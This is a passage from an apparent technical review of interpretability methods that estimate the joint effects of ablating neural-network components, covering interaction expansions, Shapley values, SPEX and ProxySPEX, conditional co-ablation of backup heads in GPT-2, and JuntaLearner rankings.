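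*Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* also resembles COAR in its design, but it adds small amounts of noise to a classifier's inputs, the measurements of particles in a jet, and leaves every component of the classifier intact. For each jet, it fits a small nonlinear network to the classifier's outputs under 50,000 random perturbations, then tests the fit on 10,000 new ones. The median $R^2$ ranges from 0.85 to 1.00, depending on the classifier and the type of jet. These fits are much better than COAR's, but a smooth function is far easier to approximate under small changes to its inputs than when a tenth of its parts are deleted.

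Other recent papers do not rely on the sum. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) scores each attention head by how much its output directly favours one answer word over another, and adds up the scores for groups of heads. It then separately measures the effect of zeroing or replacing the whole group in a single forward pass. The paper explicitly does not assume that the sum equals the measured effect, because the final normalisation and the interactions between layers can be nonlinear.

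*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests one kind of joint effect by measuring how well scores find backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. The best score computed on the intact model, a version of Kramár and colleagues' AtP\*, had an AUROC of 0.665, with a 95% confidence interval (0.47 to 0.83) that includes chance. Computing a gradient score after ablating the main heads raised the AUROC to 0.767, and comparing each head's effect before and after that ablation raised it to 0.941.

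## Why the sums miss the effect of joint ablation, and what recovers it

A leave-one-out score gives the exact effect of removing a single component. But when Shah and colleagues ablated 5% of the ResNet-50's components together, the summed scores had a correlation of only 0.34 with the true outputs. Since each score is correct on its own, the error comes entirely from adding them.

### The interaction expansion

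Let $\Delta(A) = f(z, \varnothing) - f(z, A)$ be the drop in output after ablating the set $A$. The interaction between two components is the drop from ablating both, minus the two separate drops:

$$I_{ij} = \Delta(\{i,j\}) - \Delta(\{i\}) - \Delta(\{j\})$$

A three-way interaction is whatever the joint drop of three components contains beyond their separate effects and their three pairwise interactions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* extends this to sets of any size with a standard formula, the Möbius transform:

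$$I_T = \sum_{B \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|B|}\,\Delta(B), \qquad \Delta(A) = \sum_{\varnothing \neq T \subseteq A} I_T$$

The second equation is exact for every network. Its single-component terms are the leave-one-out scores, so the error from summing them is the sum of all interactions within the ablated set.

In the three-unit network, ablating unit 1 or unit 2 alone lowers the output by 0.5, so leave-one-out predicts a drop of 1.0 for ablating both together. The true drop is 1.5, so the interaction between them is 0.5. All other interactions in this network are zero.

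A positive interaction like this one indicates that the components are redundant, each partly compensating for the loss of the other. A negative interaction arises when the output requires both components. If the output is the product $b_1 b_2$ with both factors at 1, ablating either factor or both lowers it by 1. The leave-one-out effects sum to a predicted drop of 2, so the interaction is $1 - 2 = -1$.

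Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, measured interactions for pairs of attention heads and pairs of MLP layers in GPT-2 small. They replaced the two components' values with those from an altered prompt, separately and together, and subtracted the two separate effects from the joint effect. They found clear interactions of both signs. They see this as a violation of the linearity that Shah and colleagues observed, but both findings can be true, because a good correlation across random sets of components still allows large deviations in particular pairs.

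Interactions are also numerous. A 5% ablation of the ResNet-50 removes 1,136 filters, which form 644,680 pairs, or about 568 per filter, and about 244 million triples. If the average pairwise interaction were 1/568 as large as the average separate effect, the pairs would together change the output as much as all the separate effects. A shift that is the same for every set of 1,136 filters would not lower the correlation, but the interactions differ from set to set.

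Measuring all the pairs directly is impractical because the whole network has about 258 million of them, and each would need its own forward pass for every image.

### The matching terms in the gradient expansion

The Taylor expansion behind gradient-times-parameter contains the same interactions. For a zero ablation of several components, the expansion to second order is

$$\Delta(A) \approx \sum_{i \in A} \nabla_i F \cdot \theta_i \;-\; \frac12 \sum_{i \in A} \theta_i^\top H_{ii}\,\theta_i \;-\; \sum_{\substack{i<j \\ i,j \in A}} \theta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\theta_j$$

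where $\nabla_i F$ is the gradient for component $i$'s parameters and $H_{ij}$ contains the second derivatives that involve one parameter of $i$ and one of $j$. The first sum is the gradient-times-parameter estimate. The second is each component's own curvature, which leave-one-out includes because it actually performs the single ablation. Both methods omit the cross terms in the last sum, which approximate the pairwise interactions.

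Suppose the output is $(w_1 + w_2)^2$ and both weights are 1. It is 4 with both weights intact, 1 with one weight set to zero, and 0 with both set to zero.

| Estimate of the joint drop | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| gradient-times-parameter | 4 + 4 | 8 |
| leave-one-out (includes own curvature) | 8 − 1 − 1 | 6 |
| true drop (includes the cross term) | 6 − 2 | 4 |

In the three-unit network, gradient-times-parameter predicts no change from ablating units 1 and 2 together. Its error is 1.5, of which 1.0 comes from misestimating the units' separate effects and 0.5 from their interaction.

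Running the network with a particular set of components ablated gives their exact joint effect, including interactions. It also takes less computation than summing the cross terms, even though a second backward pass can give that sum all at once. In a ResNet, the cross terms would also miss many interactions. Two filters in different layers can have a nonzero cross term, because their weights multiply each other on the way to the output. But the output is piecewise linear in the weights of any one layer, so the cross term of two filters in the same layer is zero except at kinks, even if they interact as strongly as units 1 and 2 do.

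### Better slopes for the same linear estimate

Although interactions cause all of leave-one-out's error, part of that error can be removed without adding any interaction terms. The reason is that a component's average effect changes once other components are missing. If each of the others is ablated independently with probability $p$, the average drop from ablating component $i$ is

$$w_i(p) = I_i + p\sum_{j} I_{ij} + p^2 \sum_{j<k} I_{ijk} + \dots$$

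An interaction contributes to a component's effect only when all the other components in it are already ablated, which has probability $p$ for a pair and $p^2$ for a triple. Leave-one-out is the case $p = 0$. COAR's regression estimates each component's average effect at the ablation fraction used in its training data, so its scores include the average influence of the interactions.

The table shows the result for unit 1 of the small network and for one of three identical units, any one of which alone is enough to keep the output at 1.

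| State of the other components | Unit 1 | One of three interchangeable units |
|---|---|---|
| all intact (leave-one-out) | 0.5 | 0 |
| each ablated with probability 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.0025 |
| each ablated with probability 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| averaged over all probabilities from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| all ablated | 1.0 | 1 |

The third row matches the score of 0.75 from COAR's regression on the small network. The regression and leave-one-out use the same linear formula, but the regression is never off by more than 0.125, while leave-one-out is off by 0.5 for units 1 and 2 even when its constant is set to match the intact output.

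Shah and colleagues' correlations suggest that this matters in large networks too. When 5% of the ResNet-50's components are ablated, leave-one-out accounts for about 12% of the variation between sets and COAR for about 42%. Additive scores can therefore account for at least a third of the variation that leave-one-out misses. The remaining 58% comes from both interactions that no additive score can express and errors in COAR's fitted scores, and the comparison cannot separate the two.

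The three interchangeable units show a limit of this approach. At a 5% ablation fraction, only about 12 of 100,000 random sets would remove all three, so a regression would have almost no data on the one combination that causes damage. Its scores would be near zero and would predict almost no damage from removing the whole group.

The starting point also affects what counts as an interaction. Ablating unit 1 in the intact network lowers the output by 0.5, but restoring it in a fully ablated network raises the output by 1.0. Measured from the ablated network, the leave-one-out score is a separate effect of 1.0 minus an interaction of 0.5. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the effect of activation patching on one component likewise includes interactions that depend on the state of the others.

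They warn that changing the estimator or the unit of analysis has predictable failure modes. A possible example comes from the small network, where treating units 1 and 2 as a single component gives that component a leave-one-out score of 1.5 and makes every remaining sum exact. But this requires knowing beforehand which units belong together, and the combined score no longer describes either unit on its own.

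### Redundancy and self-repair in language models

A well-documented example of redundancy is GPT-2 small's circuit for completing sentences about Mary and John. Three attention heads, the primary name movers, copy the correct name to the output. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who first described the circuit, also identified eight backup heads that take over when the primary ones are ablated.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that the intact model's logit for the correct name exceeds that for the other name by 2.57. Ablating the three primary heads lowers this margin by only 0.28, while the backup heads' direct contribution to it rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the primary and backup heads together does 1.9 times the damage predicted by summing their leave-one-out scores.

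To check that the backups cause the recovery, the same paper ablated the primary heads and held the backups' outputs at their intact values, which prevented them from responding. The margin fell by a further 0.57. The recovery is an example of self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between whole layers. When they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer partly compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training and so rewards redundancy.

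McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the score of the model's most likely next word. This can make an ablation look less harmful even when no backup component takes over. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, describe a related mechanism called anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the correct logit and later neurons subtract 0.7 in response. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

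Rushing and Nanda also examine self-repair through layer normalisation, whose divisor can shrink when an ablation makes the activations smaller. If the components' contributions to a margin total 10 before normalisation and the divisor is 5, the margin is 2.0. Ablating a head that contributes 2 of that 10 would lower the margin to 1.6 if the divisor stayed the same. If the divisor shrinks to 4.8, the remaining contributions are scaled up slightly and the margin is 1.67.

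These findings show how leave-one-out can fail in language models, but it is less clear how much they explain about the image classifiers. Batch normalisation in evaluation mode uses fixed constants, so a ResNet cannot compensate by rescaling. The Vision Transformer uses layer normalisation, yet leave-one-out predicted its joint ablations better than those of either ResNet. Rescaling is therefore unlikely to be the main source of error in that comparison. Saturation could make components redundant without any active repair, as in the small network, where units 1 and 2 interact only because of the cap.

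### Stopping the compensation

One way to remove self-repair from a score is to prevent later components from responding. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from the philosophy of causation. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so comparing the outcomes with and without her throw shows no effect. Holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle gives the expected answer, that Suzy's throw caused it to break.

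The equivalent in a network is to patch a component while pinning some later components to the values they had before the patch. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pinned components witnesses. In GPT-2's name circuit, patching the backup heads alone had an effect of 0.74, compared with 0.14 for the primary heads. With witnesses pinned, the primary heads had the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

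The 0.74 also shows that these heads matter even when the primary ones are present, so "backup" is a slightly misleading name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that they make a direct contribution of 0.57 in the intact model, although it describes them as dormant.

Pinning better identifies which heads normally contribute to the output. It is less suited to predicting the effects of ablation, because later components can change their outputs in an actual ablation. If the backups remain intact, the pinned score of 1.16 greatly overstates the damage from patching the primary heads.

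### Measuring a component after ablating others

The method in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, CoAx, instead measures how a component's effect changes when a chosen primary set $S$ is missing. The drop from ablating $u$ after $S$ is

$$\Delta(S \cup \{u\}) - \Delta(S) = \sum_{R \subseteq S} I_{R \cup \{u\}}$$

Subtracting the leave-one-out score $I_u$ leaves the sum of the interactions of every order between $u$ and the members of $S$. For unit 2 of the small network, with unit 1 as the primary set, this sum is the interaction between the two units, 0.5.

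Measurements on the intact network cannot always reveal that one unit backs up another. Suppose the output is $\max(h_1, h_2)$ with $h_1 = 2x$ and $h_2 = x$, and a third unit $h_3 = x$ is not connected to the output. At $x = 1$, units 2 and 3 have the same activation, and all four baselines give both a score of zero. Ablating either unit alone has no effect. The gradient, conductance and internal influence are also zero for both, because $h_1$ exceeds $h_2$ at every positive input and $h_3$ is unconnected. But once unit 1 is removed, ablating unit 2 lowers the output from 1 to 0, while ablating unit 3 still does nothing.

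CoAx measures the size of an effect as the variance of the logit changes across the model's whole vocabulary, weighting each word by its probability in the intact model. A shift that raises every logit equally has zero variance, so it does not count. The score is the variance with $S$ ablated minus the variance with $S$ intact.

For GPT-2 small, this means ablating each of the 141 other heads in two forward passes per prompt and adding two shared reference runs, for a total of 284 passes. The total grows with the number of candidates but does not depend on the size of $S$. Testing pairs separately would take a run for each combination of a candidate and a member of $S$, and would still miss the higher-order interactions.

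This comparison found the backup heads with an AUROC of 0.941. Average precision is a stricter measure here because so few heads are backups. It is higher when a ranking places true backups ahead of other heads, and CoAx reached 0.557, compared with 0.098 for the best score computed on the intact model. Some heads near the top of CoAx's ranking are therefore not documented backups.

Several control experiments support the interpretation:

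- The paper searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the primary heads in depth and in the damage they caused. Ablating these instead gave an average AUROC of 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing.
- Fixing the divisors of layer normalisation at their intact values raised the AUROC to 0.983. Rescaling had therefore been obscuring the backups rather than creating the signal.
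- Comparing gradient scores before and after the primary ablation gave 0.938, almost as good as CoAx itself. The gradient's poor result on the intact model came mostly from where it was taken.

The evidence that CoAx recovers a complete circuit is weaker. Adding its top eight heads to the primary circuit reduced the gap between the circuit's response to an ablation and the full model's from 0.47 to 0.24. But choosing the heads with the largest effects after the primary ablation, without subtracting their earlier effects, reduced the gap to 0.18. Another test compared the margin after ablating the primary heads together with CoAx's selection to the margin after ablating the documented backups. The two margins differed by 0.99, which is only somewhat better than the difference of 1.24 for randomly chosen heads.

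Outside the documented circuit, CoAx scores agreed with separately measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20).

The user also has to choose the primary set, so the method is better for investigating a known group of components than for predicting random ablations. The scores are variances, which have no sign, so they cannot serve as coefficients in the linear estimate. Using the conditional drop in the margin instead would give exact predictions for $S$ plus one further component, but sums over several would again miss the interactions among them.

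### Averaging over every order of removal

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) accounts for interactions by using the Shapley value, a concept from game theory. If all components are removed one at a time, a component's Shapley value is the drop in output when it is removed, averaged over all possible removal orders.

In half of the orders of the small network, unit 1 goes before unit 2 and lowers the output by 0.5. In the other half it goes after unit 2 and lowers it by 1.0, so its Shapley value is 0.75. In terms of the expansion, the Shapley value divides every interaction equally among the components involved:

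$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{I_T}{|T|}$$

The values add up to the total drop from ablating all the components. This is a form of completeness, with ablated components as the baseline instead of a reference input.

Ghorbani and Zou report that removing the 30 filters with the highest values effectively destroyed the accuracy of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. Their method also identified important filters better than common approaches based on activations. Both results are about how filters rank, so they do not show that the sum of their values predicts the size of a joint effect.

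Exact Shapley values can't be computed in practice because there are far too many orders in which to ablate the components. Even one random order takes as many ablated runs as leave-one-out and gives just one noisy measurement per component. Ghorbani and Zou therefore use a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which takes most of its measurements on components that might still be among the top few. They report that it finds the top components orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods of approximating Shapley values. The linear estimate doesn't benefit from this speedup because it needs reasonably accurate scores for all components.

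Shapley values also give equal weight to lightly and heavily ablated networks, which makes them poorly suited to predicting 5% ablations. At that fraction, the best slope for unit 1 is 0.525, but its Shapley value is 0.75. In the ResNets, ablating 15% of the filters caused a significant drop in accuracy, so much of the average comes from networks that barely work. Fitting a regression at the intended ablation fraction avoids this problem.

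### Adding interactions to the estimate

If additive scores cannot describe the joint effects, one can add terms for groups of components. *SPEX* and its successor ProxySPEX, from Butler and colleagues, do this with a Fourier transform for functions of on-off variables:

$$f(A) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|A \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

Each coefficient $F(T)$ belongs to a group of components $T$, and its sign flips whenever one more member of the group is ablated. The small network has five nonzero coefficients: 0.625 for the empty group, 0.375 each for units 1 and 2, −0.25 for unit 3, and −0.125 for units 1 and 2 together. Added with the appropriate signs, they reproduce all eight outputs exactly. For example, with units 1 and 2 ablated, the sum is 0.625 − 0.375 − 0.375 − 0.25 − 0.125 = −0.5.

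The squared coefficients also divide up the variation between sets. The three single units account for 95.7% of it and the pair for the other 4.3%, which no additive scores can explain when every set is equally likely.

A network with $n$ components has $2^n$ coefficients, so both methods assume that only a few are large. *SPEX* chooses which sets to ablate using an error-correcting code, the kind used in telecommunications to reconstruct garbled messages. It can then identify the groups with large coefficients from the pattern of outputs, without testing every possible group. It can handle about 1,000 input features, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods. With the paper's settings, 1,000 features take roughly 38,000 runs.

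ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many model evaluations as SPEX. Butler and colleagues noticed that large coefficients tend to be nested. If a group of three features has a large coefficient, the pairs within it usually do too. In two tasks, more than 80% of the smaller groups formed by dropping one feature also had coefficients among the largest.

Butler and colleagues exploit this with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones. A tree that checks a second feature only when the first is missing expresses an interaction between the two. ProxySPEX fits the trees to the network's outputs, then extracts the trees' Fourier coefficients. In the two tasks where they tested this, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

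The ProxySPEX experiment pruned attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using questions on US history and three neighbouring layers at a time, from the beginning, middle or end of the model. ProxySPEX selected better heads to remove than the Lasso or the best of 5,000 random choices. Interactions made up a larger share of the variation in the later layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

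These methods would be harder to apply to the ResNet-50. The number of runs for *SPEX* grows with the number of large coefficients. If about 4,000 coefficients were large for an image, its formula would give roughly 890,000 runs, nearly nine times as many as COAR used. Both methods also ablate about half of the components in a typical run, which would leave a ResNet useless. Restricting the ablations to a few layers, as in the Llama experiment, reduces this problem but excludes interactions with the other layers.

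Boosted trees do not strictly require half of the components to be missing, so one could fit them to the same ablation data as COAR. This would directly test how much of COAR's remaining error comes from interactions. Rare combinations would still be hard to learn, and Butler and colleagues found that the trees do poorly when interactions are not nested.

### Searching for the set directly

Finding the most influential group of components may not require scores for every component. A greedy search starts with the component that has the largest effect, then repeatedly adds the one with the largest additional effect given those already chosen. It repeats leave-one-out after every choice, which accounts for interactions with the chosen components but takes many runs.

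Yan and colleagues replace this search with gradient descent. They give each component a number between 0 and 1 that controls how far its value moves from the original towards its value on an altered prompt. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together to increase the effect on the output. A gradually increasing penalty pushes them towards 0 or 1 and keeps the number of selected components small. The gradients are computed in networks where many components have already changed, rather than in the intact network.

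The experiment tested the method on how strongly models link occupations to gender. The effect size in the table is the relative change in how likely an anti-stereotypical continuation is compared with a stereotypical one. The runs selected 10% of the attention heads, but the times cover the whole search up to 40%.

| Selection method | GPT-2 medium, effect | GPT-2 medium, minutes | Llama-3.2-1B, effect | Llama-3.2-1B, minutes |
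|---|---|---|---|---|
| best of 1,000 random sets | 0.138 | 7.2 | 0.322 | 51.2 |
| largest single effects | 0.191 | 2.8 | 0.279 | 26.6 |
| greedy search | 0.208 | 357.3 | not reported | not reported |
| gradient search | 0.203 | 1.6 | 0.752 | 5.8 |

(The GPT-2 results use the WinoGender dataset and the Llama results WinoBias.)

In GPT-2 medium, choosing the heads with the largest single effects achieved 92% of the greedy result, so interactions made little difference to the selection. In Llama-3.2-1B, the same approach did worse than the best random set, but this was not a general rule for that model. On WinoGender, it beat the gradient search at 10%, by 0.450 to 0.366. The gradient search had a more consistent advantage for MLP neurons.

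The method returns one set of components for one objective and does not predict the effect of ablating any other set. Yan and colleagues also note that it requires tuning and may not find the best set.

JuntaLearner, the method in *Slaying the Hydra*, learns a ranking instead. It gives each attention head an adjustable probability of being selected, draws random sets of heads, patches each set as a whole and raises the probabilities of heads in damaging sets. It starts with large sets, which can expose redundant heads, and moves to smaller ones to distinguish between the heads within them. In some configurations it also pins later heads as witnesses.

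Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the rankings on five tasks in each of three language models. They measured the damage from patching the top heads, the performance that remained when the model kept only the top heads, and the damage to the chosen task minus the average damage to other tasks. The scores below give extra weight to small sets, and higher is better:

| Ranking | Damage | Remaining performance | Damage minus side effects |
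|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| exact single effects, with sign | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| exact single effects, by size only | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner was barely better than ranking heads by their exact individual effects. Discarding the sign of those effects lowered performance much more than ignoring interactions did. The tuned results look better, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose the settings by their scores on the same measures, which biases the comparison in favour of the tuned results.

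Starting with large sets improved the rankings in all three models. Pinning every eligible witness worsened them on all three measures in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, even though GPT-2's backup heads were the motivating example. In Qwen3-1.7B, pinning reduced side effects but lowered the other two scores.

JuntaLearner's running time does not grow with the number of candidate heads. On Llama-3.1-8B it took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for measuring each head's effect exactly, one head at a time. On the two smaller models it was two to eight times slower than measuring the heads one at a time.
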